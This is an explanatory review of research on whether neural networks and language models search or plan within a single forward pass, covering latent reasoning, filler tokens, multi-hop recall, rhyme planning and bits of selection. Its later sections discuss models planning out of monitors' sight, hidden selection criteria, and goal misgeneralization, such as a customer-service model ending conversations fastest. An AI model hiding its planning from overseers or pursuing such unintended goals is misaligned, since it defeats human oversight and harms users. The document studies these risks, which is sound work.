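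| Steps taken | Different next steps after hidden reasoning | Different next steps after written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.8 | 3.7 |
| 2 | 20.4 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 20.0 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 17.2 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 15.8 | 1.3 |

Hidden states clearly leave more options open than written steps do. At least one of the 100 attempts was right for 69–82% of problems with hidden states, compared with 44–62% after written steps. But the model got no better at choosing among these options, since its most common answer was no more accurate overall and was about four percentage points less accurate after five steps.

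Breadth-first search should add candidates in every round, but here the number of options falls after the second step. Cui and colleagues conclude that the model drops some paths before exploring them properly. This could still be search, since guided search also drops candidates, but only if the model drops paths because they scored badly, which the experiment didn't test. The number of options may also fall simply because a nearly finished solution has fewer ways to continue, and it falls after written steps too.

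Whether a state holds several paths seems to depend on how the model learned to use it. *Reasoning by Superposition*, for example, studies a model trained to find paths. *Emergence of Superposition* (2025) explains mathematically how training can produce such states in a simplified version of the same network. *LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition* (2025) claims a similar result for language models, with reasoning chains 2.7 to 5.5 times shorter than written ones.

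*The Illusion of Superposition?* (2026) used probes and the logit lens to compare three ways to get a model to reason in hidden states. Only models trained from scratch showed signs of holding several candidates at once. In models that had first learned ordinary language, the candidates collapsed into one or the model used a shortcut instead, even after further training on hidden reasoning. For models without that further training, the paper's explanation is that learning to predict text teaches a model to settle on a single next word.

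Among the models trained from scratch, success depended on how many numbers each state contained, not on how many layers the model had. This makes sense if every path takes up part of the state. Feeding the state back gives a transformer more rounds without making room for more candidates in each state.

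## Do language models weigh several options within one pass?

A chess network chooses among legal moves, but a language model can be given almost any kind of choice. Experimenters can therefore list the options in the prompt and test whether the model picks the best one without writing out its reasoning.

One early experiment used two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo. Each model got a list of lettered pairs, consisting of an index and some digits:

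- A: 1, [2, 1, 3]
- B: 2, [1, 2, 3]
- C: 0, [2, 3, 1]

The index gives the position of the digit that counts, starting from zero. A is therefore worth 1, B is worth 3 and C is worth 2, so the model should answer B. No pair's value depends on another's, so the task requires only one-shot evaluation.

The experiment had three versions. In the first, the model could write out its reasoning. In the second, it read the instructions, then the list, and had to answer with a single letter. The third also required a single letter, but the list came before the instructions. In these models, information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the positions that held the list couldn't use the instructions. The model had to recall all the values in the last few positions.

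GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo both did much better with written reasoning. Without it, GPT-3.5-turbo failed whether the instructions came first or last, while GPT-4-turbo had some success, but only when they came first.

The failure in the third version may have little to do with comparing options, because GPT-4-turbo also did badly when it had to give the value of a single pair and the instructions came last. Oddly, GPT-3.5-turbo did better at this. The experimenter ran the whole test in a day with barely tuned prompts, so the results are weak evidence of the best these models could do.

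### Why it helps to give each candidate its own position

A transformer's design suggests one reason the order of the prompt mattered. Each layer applies the same weights at every position, so if pair A is at one position and pair B at another, a single routine can score both at once.

Each position has only one list of numbers per layer, and that layer's weights process the list once. To score 30 pairs in parallel at one position, the network would need 30 copies of the scoring routine, each working on a different part of the list. If the routine used a million weights, the copies would use 30 million, and training would have to produce each copy separately.

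The networks in the earlier studies could spread their computation across many positions. Leela has one position for each square of the board, and the path-finding transformers that merge sets store one set at each vertex.

By this argument, scoring candidates at a single position is possible but takes a lot of computation. The copies could share some steps, and simple scores take little computation. For example, the output step of a language model scores the whole vocabulary at one position, using one list of weights per word. A model could also assign candidates to positions that hold unrelated words, but it would need a rule for which candidate goes where.

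### Room to work in

Experimenters can provide extra positions by adding filler tokens, such as a row of dots, between the question and the answer. *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens* describes how a model could use them to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers by one-shot evaluation. Each position would test a different possible divisor, and a later layer would return the largest one that worked.

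Early tests found little benefit from filler tokens. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) got small transformers to use these tokens, but only by training the models on examples designed for the purpose.

Later models benefit without any such training. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gave models generated arithmetic problems with five to seven operations and required them to answer immediately. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (Greenblatt, 2025) compares three prompts: the problem alone, the problem followed by the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler, and the problem stated ten times.

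| Model | Problem alone | With filler | Stated ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 10.5% | 10.3% | 10.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 16.7% | 18.0% | 17.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 26.2% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8% | 58.7% | 59.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2% | 31.8% | 68.3% |

Gemini may have done worse with filler because of how it was tested. Its reasoning can't be switched off, so Greenblatt used a workaround and counted an answer as wrong if the model returned any reasoning. On easy competition mathematics, adding filler and repeating the problem each raised Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45% to 51%.

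Repeating a problem may help because each word can use only the text before it, so words in the second copy can use the whole first copy. This reason doesn't apply to dots. In the task with lettered pairs, a second copy of the list would come after the instructions, so the model could score each pair at its position in the second copy.

### More width, but no more depth

Filler tokens, like the pause tokens in the ProsQA experiments, add parallel computation but no dependent steps. A model that uses them therefore still can't exceed the limit that He and colleagues derived for a fixed number of passes.

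It makes no difference whether the model writes the dots itself. If it does, it runs a separate pass for each dot, but it feeds only another dot back to the first layer.

*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) examines what models do at these positions. One task was a chain of equations with meaningless variable names, such as "If ab = 12 and cd = 2ab + 5, what is 3cd − 7?" The model has to work out 24, 29, 87 and 80 in that order. With filler, accuracy on such problems rose from 31% to 61% for DeepSeek V3 and from 18% to 36% for Kimi K2, another large open model.

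The logit lens showed that, without filler, DeepSeek computed the values at the final position, with the first values in earlier layers and the answer in later ones. With 25 dots, the values appeared at roughly the same depths and in the same order, but across many positions. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. So the dots seem to spread the computation of one ordinary pass across positions, as the theory predicts, though this comparison rests on a visual summary of one task.

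Brauer and colleagues also checked that the model uses the information it stores at the dots. They copied that information from a run on one problem into a run on another with the same arithmetic but a different middle value. The first problem's answer rose from 236th to 15th place among the second run's possible outputs. The model gave that answer in only 6% of cases, so it also relied on information from elsewhere.

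When DeepSeek wrongly answered questions that required adding two facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, both facts were consistently readable at the dots, but their sum was not. The model had retrieved the facts in parallel but failed at the addition, which depended on both.

### How many facts can build on one another?

Questions with several "hops" measure dependent steps more directly. For example, "Which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death?" takes two hops, because the model has to recall that Tesla died at 86 before it can look up element 86, radon. Each step has just one option, so this isn't search, but guided expansion also needs dependent steps.

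Earlier models mostly failed to combine two facts within one pass. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni and colleagues (2024) trained models on invented facts to ensure they hadn't already seen the combined answer. The models couldn't combine two invented facts without writing down the first, but they sometimes succeeded when one was real.

*Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) used only real facts, in combinations unlikely to appear in any text. Guessing the most common answer would give less than 5% accuracy.

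| Model | 2 hops | 3 hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4 with filler | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro with filler | 60% | 34% |

All the models scored at or near chance on four hops. Greenblatt thinks there is a bit less than a 10% chance that hidden reasoning greatly inflated Gemini's results.

Filler helps with a chain of facts even though it can't add depth. A model may have enough layers to follow a chain of three facts and still fail because one of the steps is unreliable. Filler gives the model more positions, so it can attempt the same recall several times in parallel.

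Greenblatt also compared chains of facts with sums, where a model can recall the facts in parallel. The models did better on the sums, but by less than Greenblatt expected. When adding six facts, Gemini came within 10 of the correct total 75% of the time, although half of the totals were 288 or more. One question combined a sum with a chain: "Which element's atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube?" Gemini gave the correct answer, lead, 80% of the time with filler and 20% without. Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 never answered it correctly.

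These abilities have been improving quickly. By one estimate, Opus 4.5 can immediately answer about half of the mathematics problems that would take a strong high school student 3.5 minutes, and the solving time of problems that models can answer this way has doubled every nine months. But the student times are Opus 4.5's own guesses.

### The newest measurements

*ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish et al., 2026) tested 15 open models in October with reasoning switched off. The results depended heavily on whether the models had to recall the facts or could read them in the prompt. From memory, the three highlighted models correctly answered 37–64% of two-hop questions and at most 12% of four-hop questions, though they knew every fact involved. When the prompt stated the facts, under invented names and mixed with 16 similar chains, the same models got at least 94% right at up to three hops. One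 of them, Kimi, then fell to 81% at four hops, 58% at five and 29% at six.

As in the example of the author's birthplace, a model that recalls facts from memory may reach the first one too late to look up the second. If the facts are in the prompt, attention heads in many layers can look them up. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that models combined facts reliably when the second step resembled the second steps they had trained on, but failed otherwise, even if they knew both facts. It proposes reusing the same layers to fix this.

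Even large models may need a great deal of training to learn to answer two-step questions. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), only the largest transformers, with 8 billion weights and a trillion tokens of training text, reached about 50% on a task that required two steps to find a person's birth year. Adding 500 tokens of unrelated text before the question removed most of their advantage over guessing. Every model could answer the one-step version almost perfectly.

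Of these results, the one on graphs is the most relevant to search. Detkov and colleagues gave the models a list of the connections between 50 to 60 nodes, with about three connections per node. The three highlighted models could name a neighbour of a given node 99–100% of the time, but a node exactly two steps away only 9–40% of the time. A random guess at the latter would succeed roughly one time in seven, since about eight nodes are two steps away in a typical graph of this size.

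This is much worse than their results on two-hop chains, even though the prompt contains all the information in both cases. Each fact in a chain leads to only one other, while in the graph the model has to choose among several branches and rule out nodes closer than two steps. The transformers trained only on path-finding learned to expand many branches at once, but general-purpose models apparently don't do this reliably, at least when the prompt gives the graph as a list of connections.

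### Planning a rhyme

Some of the best evidence that a language model holds several options at once comes from a 2025 Anthropic study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. Given the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

To test whether the model looked for a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line, the researchers trained an auxiliary network to break down the model's activations into features, patterns that each tend to respond to one concept. They then traced how the features affected one another.

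At the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line, features for the sound of "it" activated features for both "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features later promoted the word "like", which sets up a comparison with a rabbit. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, the model wrote a line that ended in "habit" instead.

The researchers also added features for a new word, either "rabbit" or "green", at the line breaks of 25 other poems. The model ended its line with that word in 70% of cases, and often restructured the line to make it fit. The same change had no effect anywhere but the line break. But they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their method may have missed the rest, or the model may not always plan.

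The model evidently had two candidates before it chose between them, and its choice affected the words that came before the rhyme. It is less clear whether it *evaluated* them. The rhyme sound works somewhat like a criterion, since the researchers could replace it and change which words the model favoured. But the sound also produced the candidates, much as looking up "it" in a rhyming dictionary gives a list of words that all qualify. The researchers found no later step that checked the two words against a separate standard, such as how well each would fit the story about the carrot. The model may simply have chosen the word with the stronger feature.

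### Plans that other models make, and don't make

Two kinds of influence can help distinguish a plan from a prediction. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) require that a representation of a future word cause the model both to produce that word (forward planning) and to write earlier words that lead up to it (backward planning).

The study tested this on short sentences. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose "an" before it can say "accountant". Of the five Qwen-3 models whose internals the study examined, only the largest, with 14 billion weights, usually chose "an" when it was right. Setting the features for the planned word to zero made "an" less likely. In examples where models chose the wrong article, multiplying these features by five greatly increased the probability of "an", even in models with 4 and 8 billion weights.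 The smaller models therefore had a connection from the planned noun to the article, but often didn't activate the noun's features strongly enough to use it.

*What's the plan?* (2026) found a similar effect in all 23 models it tested. Pushing a model's activations toward an answer such as "eye" changed how often it wrote "a" or "an" before the answer. This shows what happens when an experimenter strengthens a plan, but not that the model usually makes one.

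Over longer distances, the results are mostly negative. Hanna and Ameisen had Qwen-3 models complete 985 couplets. The larger ones rhymed more than half the time and often identified a rhyme in advance, but they showed little sign of shaping the rest of the line around it.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, looked for information about the rhyme inside three families of open models with up to 70 billion weights. In the largest model of each family, a probe could predict the rhyme from the activations at the line break. But replacing those activations with ones from a poem with a different rhyme had a substantial effect only on Gemma 3 27B, which changed its rhyme in up to 63% of attempts. The others continued to rely on the last word of the first line and apparently never used the information at the line break.

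In Gemma, five attention heads carry most of the information about the rhyme to the line break, at around layer 30 of 62. This estimate comes from only five pairs of prompts. In ordinary text, Ma and Rui's probes predicted the word eight tokens ahead no better than word frequencies did, so models seem to make long-range plans only when a task calls for them.

### Several candidates with different strengths

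In July 2026, Anthropic researchers used a new method, the Jacobian lens, to look for unspoken words inside more recent Claude models. It estimates how much an activation would raise the chance of each word appearing now or later, averaged over many texts. It works in earlier layers than the logit lens does.

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a first line ending in "night". At the start of the next line, the lens showed "fight". Replacing "fight" with "light" changed the end of the line from "coming fight" to "morning light", so the planned word again affected the word before it.

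The lens can also show many candidates at once. The researchers asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and read the lens just before the model named one. They ranked ten possible answers by how strongly they appeared in the lens, and the ranking closely matched the model's final scores. The match improved in later layers. In another task, the model had to count the characters in a 40-character line, and "forty" appeared in the lens together with 39, 41, 43, "thirty" and "fifty".

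These strengths behave somewhat like scores, because the model is more likely to output a stronger candidate, but they don't show how the model arrived at them. The numbers near 40 may just reflect an imprecise count. Even in the sports example, the model had no stated criterion for preferring one answer to another.

The same method gives much clearer evidence of steps that depend on earlier ones. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21 first, then 42 several layers later, and 49 only near the end. Patching confirmed that these layers mattered for the calculation. In a question asking how many legs the animal that spins webs has, swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Similar swaps worked in 70% of 50 two-step questions for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

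### Do the strengths affect what comes up later?

Language models can thus hold several candidates at the same depth, and they can also use one result to compute the next. Guided expansion would combine these abilities, but none of these studies shows a model doing so within a single pass.

One of Gurnee and colleagues' experiments comes fairly close to showing a model weighing options within one pass. In the prompt, the model had last chosen option A, the outcome had made it either happy or sad, and it now had to choose A or B. Words such as "repeat" appeared in the lens after a happy outcome, and words such as "switch" appeared after a sad one. Swapping the "repeat" and "switch" representations reversed the choice. The evaluation therefore determined a strategy, which determined the option the model chose. But the prompt supplied both the evaluation and the two options, so the model didn't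 have to score a candidate or generate a new one.

In the rhyming experiment, "habit" was already active before the researchers suppressed "rabbit". The model could therefore switch to "habit" without generating a new candidate, as we would expect from one-shot evaluation.

A better test would weaken "rabbit" in a middle layer, with an unrelated word as a control, and check whether new rhymes appear in later layers of the same pass. The test should use the pass at the line break, because once the model has started the second line, it can use the words it has already written to switch rhymes.

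## What does the threshold change for claims about learned optimizers?

People who ask whether a network searches usually want to know how unusual a plan it can find, whether it will cope with unfamiliar situations, whether researchers could locate and replace its goal, or whether it could plan without anyone noticing. Only some of these answers depend on the number of rounds.

### Selection measured in bits

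If a process draws n candidates at random and keeps the one with the highest score, any particular outcome becomes at most n times as likely as in a single draw, because it has only n chances to come up. Hubinger and colleagues count one bit for each halving of the search space, so this selection supplies at most log₂ n bits. The limit is 6 bits for 64 candidates and rises by one bit each time the number of candidates doubles.

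The average is lower. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, studied this method for language models, where a program draws n replies and returns the one that a reward function scores highest. They measured the shift in the output by averaging the logarithm of each returned reply's new probability divided by its old one. In bits, they proved that this average is at most

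log₂ n − 1.44 × (n − 1)/n,

which is 4.6 for 64 candidates. Earlier papers had treated the formula as exact, but it can be far too high. If a model can only answer yes or no, with equal probability, the shift never exceeds one bit, however many answers the program draws.

Suppose the process builds a plan in five steps. At each step, it draws 64 continuations of the plan so far, scores them and keeps the best. Each step can make its outcome up to 64 times as likely, so a complete plan can become up to 64⁵ (about a billion) times as likely. In general, r steps with n candidates each supply up to r log₂ n bits.

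| Process | Evaluations | Maximum selection |
|---|---|---|
| One round of 64 | 64 | 6 bits |
| One round of 320 | 320 | 8.3 bits |
| Five rounds of 64 | 320 | 30 bits |
| Thirty rounds of 2 | 60 | 30 bits |
| One round of 1,073,741,824 | 1,073,741,824 | 30 bits |

Beirami and colleagues' limit on the average shift also adds up across blocks when a program chooses a text one block at a time. Choosing five blocks from 64 options each can shift the output by at most 22.9 bits on average. A single round of selection would need about 21 million replies to have the same limit.

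The extra bits depend on being able to score unfinished plans. For example, a combination lock with five dials of 64 positions each has about a billion combinations. If each dial clicks at its correct position, a thief needs at most 320 tests to open the lock. If the lock gives no sign until all five dials are right, 320 tests rule out at most 320 combinations, whether the thief makes them one after another or all at once.

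A lock that clicks also shows that 30 bits don't always take several rounds. Five thieves could each test one dial at the same time, because the right position of one dial doesn't depend on the others. Steps have to happen in sequence only when the value of a later step depends on an earlier one, as with the rook move that follows the knight sacrifice.

Bits of selection measure how selective a process is but not whether it selects well. A chess program that judges positions only by counting pieces could apply 30 bits of selection and still miss a checkmate.

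Anyone who calls a network a powerful optimizer needs to know how many candidates it compares and, if it uses several rounds, how well it judges unfinished plans. Scoring 30 legal moves once provides at most 4.9 bits of selection. Three guided rounds of 20 positions, which might fit in Leela's network, would provide at most 13 bits.

### Does search help in unfamiliar situations?

Hubinger and colleagues argue that varied environments favour mesa-optimizers. Training can tune a network's responses to each kind of situation, or it can build a procedure that works out a response when the situation arises. With more kinds of situation, each one gets a smaller share of the tuning, but the procedure can still use all its computation on whichever one arises.

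They illustrate this with a toy model. Training has P bits of selection to spend on N kinds of situation, each of which requires completely different behaviour. Building a procedure that supplies x bits costs f(x) of them. Each situation then gets

(P − f(x))/N + x.

Suppose P is 1,000 bits, and a procedure that compares 64 candidates uses 300 of them and supplies 6 bits for each kind of situation. With 10 kinds of situation, tuning alone supplies 100 bits for each, while the procedure and the remaining tuning together supply 76. With 1,000 kinds, tuning alone supplies 1 bit for each, and the combination supplies 6.7.

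The result is the same however the procedure obtains its 6 bits, so the argument applies to one-shot evaluation too. But any kind of search has a smaller advantage in practice than in the model, because real situations have a lot in common. What a network learns from one chess position helps it in many others.

A fixed repertoire also helps only if it contains a suitable option. A delivery robot that has learned 64 manoeuvres could score them all when it meets a new obstacle, but if the only way through is a particular sequence of five of them, it would have to build that sequence step by step.

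If the scores are wrong in the new situation, more rounds don't help and can make things worse, because each round favours candidates that the network overrates. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes a similar problem in a system that plans with a learned model of the world and a learned model of reward. Improving the world model would probably make the system more competent, but if the reward model is biased, that competence would also go towards pursuing the wrong goal.

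Hubinger and colleagues also argue that search is compact. Listing every turn in a long maze can take more information than describing a general method for solving mazes, so training that favours simple programs might produce the method. One-shot evaluation saves less information, because the network still has to store its candidates or have a way to generate them.

In *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, Ivan Vendrov objects that training doesn't select for the shortest program. It adjusts a computation of fixed size, which he pictures as at most 50 serial steps with 100 million multiplications and additions in each. Shortening the program's description doesn't reduce this computation, and comparing candidates uses some that could have gone into a better direct answer. If a network scores 64 candidates separately, each gets on average at most 1/64 of the computation.

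Vendrov counts as search any process that evaluates several candidates and returns the best, so the objection to learned search covers one-shot evaluation. The objection is weaker for tasks such as random mazes, where a network has few shortcuts to learn. Vendrov became considerably more open to learned search after reading a reply by John Wentworth.

### Could researchers replace the goal?

Wentworth's interest in search comes partly from a proposal for aligning AI systems, which the essay *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* calls "Just Retarget the Search". It assumes that a network has developed a general-purpose search process and an internal concept of something we would want it to pursue, such as what the user intends. Researchers would then:

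1. find the concept inside the network
2. find the search process
3. rewire the search process so that it pursues the concept.

If training produced the wrong internal goal, this would correct it. Researchers would still have to choose the right target, and Wentworth doesn't consider the method robust enough for a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

The method requires an objective that researchers can change without rebuilding everything else. One-shot evaluation can meet this requirement, which doesn't depend on the number of rounds. For example, if a travel model proposes ten itineraries and scores them with a routine that takes the criterion as an input, researchers could replace "price" with "carbon emissions".

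But changing the criterion doesn't change the ten itineraries. If the model has learned to propose only cheap flights, it will now pick the one with the lowest emissions, but never a train. A commenter on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* made this objection more generally: a model might choose among 10 plans, or even a million, but most of the work would be deciding which plans to generate. Choosing one of ten plans provides at most about 3.3 bits of information, and choosing one of a million at most about 20.

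Guided expansion could do better because the new goal would also influence which candidates the network builds. Wentworth's *What's General-Purpose Search* (2022) gives another reason why repeated search might help. A program that plans a route from Los Angeles to Seattle can first look for one from Los Angeles to Sacramento, using the same procedure with a different destination. A search that calls itself on smaller problems therefore needs to take its goal as an input. Vendrov accepted this argument only for recurrent networks, which can reuse their layers.

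However, an efficient search may contain many parts that serve only its original goal. Another commenter imagined changing Stockfish's goal from winning to having as many pawns as possible. The engine could still generate moves, but its rules for judging them and its tables of solved endgames would be useless. But Wentworth expects many shortcuts to depend more on the environment than on the goal. In a road network, for example, straight-line distance is a useful guide to almost any destination.

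None of the networks that researchers have examined seems to have both a replaceable goal and guided expansion. The path-finding transformers take their goal from the input, but their expansion appears to be unguided. The evidence of guidance is strongest for the Sokoban network, but that network has no obvious separate score to rewire.

### Does limited depth rule out hidden planning?

If dangerous plans can come only from guided expansion over many rounds, the limited depth of a forward pass is somewhat reassuring. To search for longer, a language model would have to write down intermediate results, which people or monitoring programs could read. Brown-Cohen and colleagues infer from complexity theory that a network with limited depth would have difficulty doing much planning in one pass.

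A few rounds could still narrow the options a great deal. With 32 candidates per round and informative scores, the 12 or so rounds that might fit in one pass of Gemma 3 27B would allow up to 60 bits of selection. Nobody has shown that the model does anything like this, but its depth alone doesn't rule it out.

The reassurance is weaker for networks that loop their layers or feed unreadable states back into themselves, because they can run more rounds before writing anything.

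It also depends on whether the written reasoning is readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking whether people can use it to answer questions about how the model reasoned, and looking at what training rewarded. Imitating human writing should keep the reasoning understandable, but training a model to solve hard problems gives it an incentive other than imitation. They warn that much more of this training could make the text harder to interpret.

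A harmful objective can affect a choice made in one round, even if long hidden plans are impossible. The customer service model, for example, picks whichever reply would end the conversation fastest.

A model that chooses between two possible continuations at the start of each of 100 sentences can apply up to 100 bits of selection to the whole text without running more than one round in any pass. Readers might not be able to tell what criterion it used, even though they would see every sentence.

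A system can also pursue the wrong goal without searching. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) study systems that receive correct feedback during training and remain capable in a new situation, but behave as if they had an unintended goal. Their definition doesn't require the system to represent a goal internally, and they point out that this failure "can occur without explicit search".

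In one of their examples, an agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following it. It still moved skilfully around obstacles, but it accumulated penalties even though it could observe its own rewards. When they turned its view upside down, however, it got stuck, which was a loss of ability rather than a change of goal.

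They found a similar failure in Gopher, a language model with 280 billion weights. Its prompt contained ten examples of asking for the values of two unknowns before evaluating an expression. When then given 6 + 2, it responded "What's 6?" The model behaved as if its goal were to ask at least one question before answering.

The researchers deliberately designed many of their examples, so these don't show how common the problem is. But they do show that finding no search in a network doesn't establish that it will pursue the intended goal. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) raises the possibility that a sufficiently capable system that behaves as if it is pursuing an unintended goal is misaligned in practice, whatever its internal representations.

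The disagreement is again partly about words. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that goal misgeneralization may be the same as having a misaligned mesa-optimizer if mesa-optimization is defined broadly enough. It uses a separate term so that its claims don't depend on a definition of optimization.

Search may still make such failures more severe. Vendrov suspects that systems that search are more likely to fail catastrophically in new situations than equally capable systems that act as controllers. This comparison is speculative, but it is a reason to find out how a system works.

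### Wording a claim about search

Suppose researchers examine a network that plans routes for delivery vans. Layer 8 contains 12 possible first stops, each with an estimated fuel cost. Layer 14 contains a second stop for each, and layer 20 contains the total cost of each two-stop route. The network picks the cheapest route. When the researchers raise the estimated cost of one first stop in layer 8, the network may pick a different route, but layer 14 still contains the second stop that follows that first stop.

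| What counts as search | How to describe the finding |
|---|---|
| Scoring candidates and choosing among them | The network searches by comparing 12 routes and picking the one with the lowest fuel cost. |
| Building new candidates from earlier ones | The network searches two stops ahead, extending all 12 first stops before it picks a route. |
| Using scores to decide which candidates to extend | The network compares 12 two-stop routes, but the experiment found no sign of search, because a higher cost didn't stop it from extending a route. |

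If the delivery company wanted punctual deliveries, the finding is equally bad news under all three descriptions, because the network chooses by fuel cost. None of the descriptions implies that the network could build a 20-stop route the same way. To claim that they can retarget the network, the researchers would have to replace fuel cost with delivery time and show that the network then picks the fastest route.
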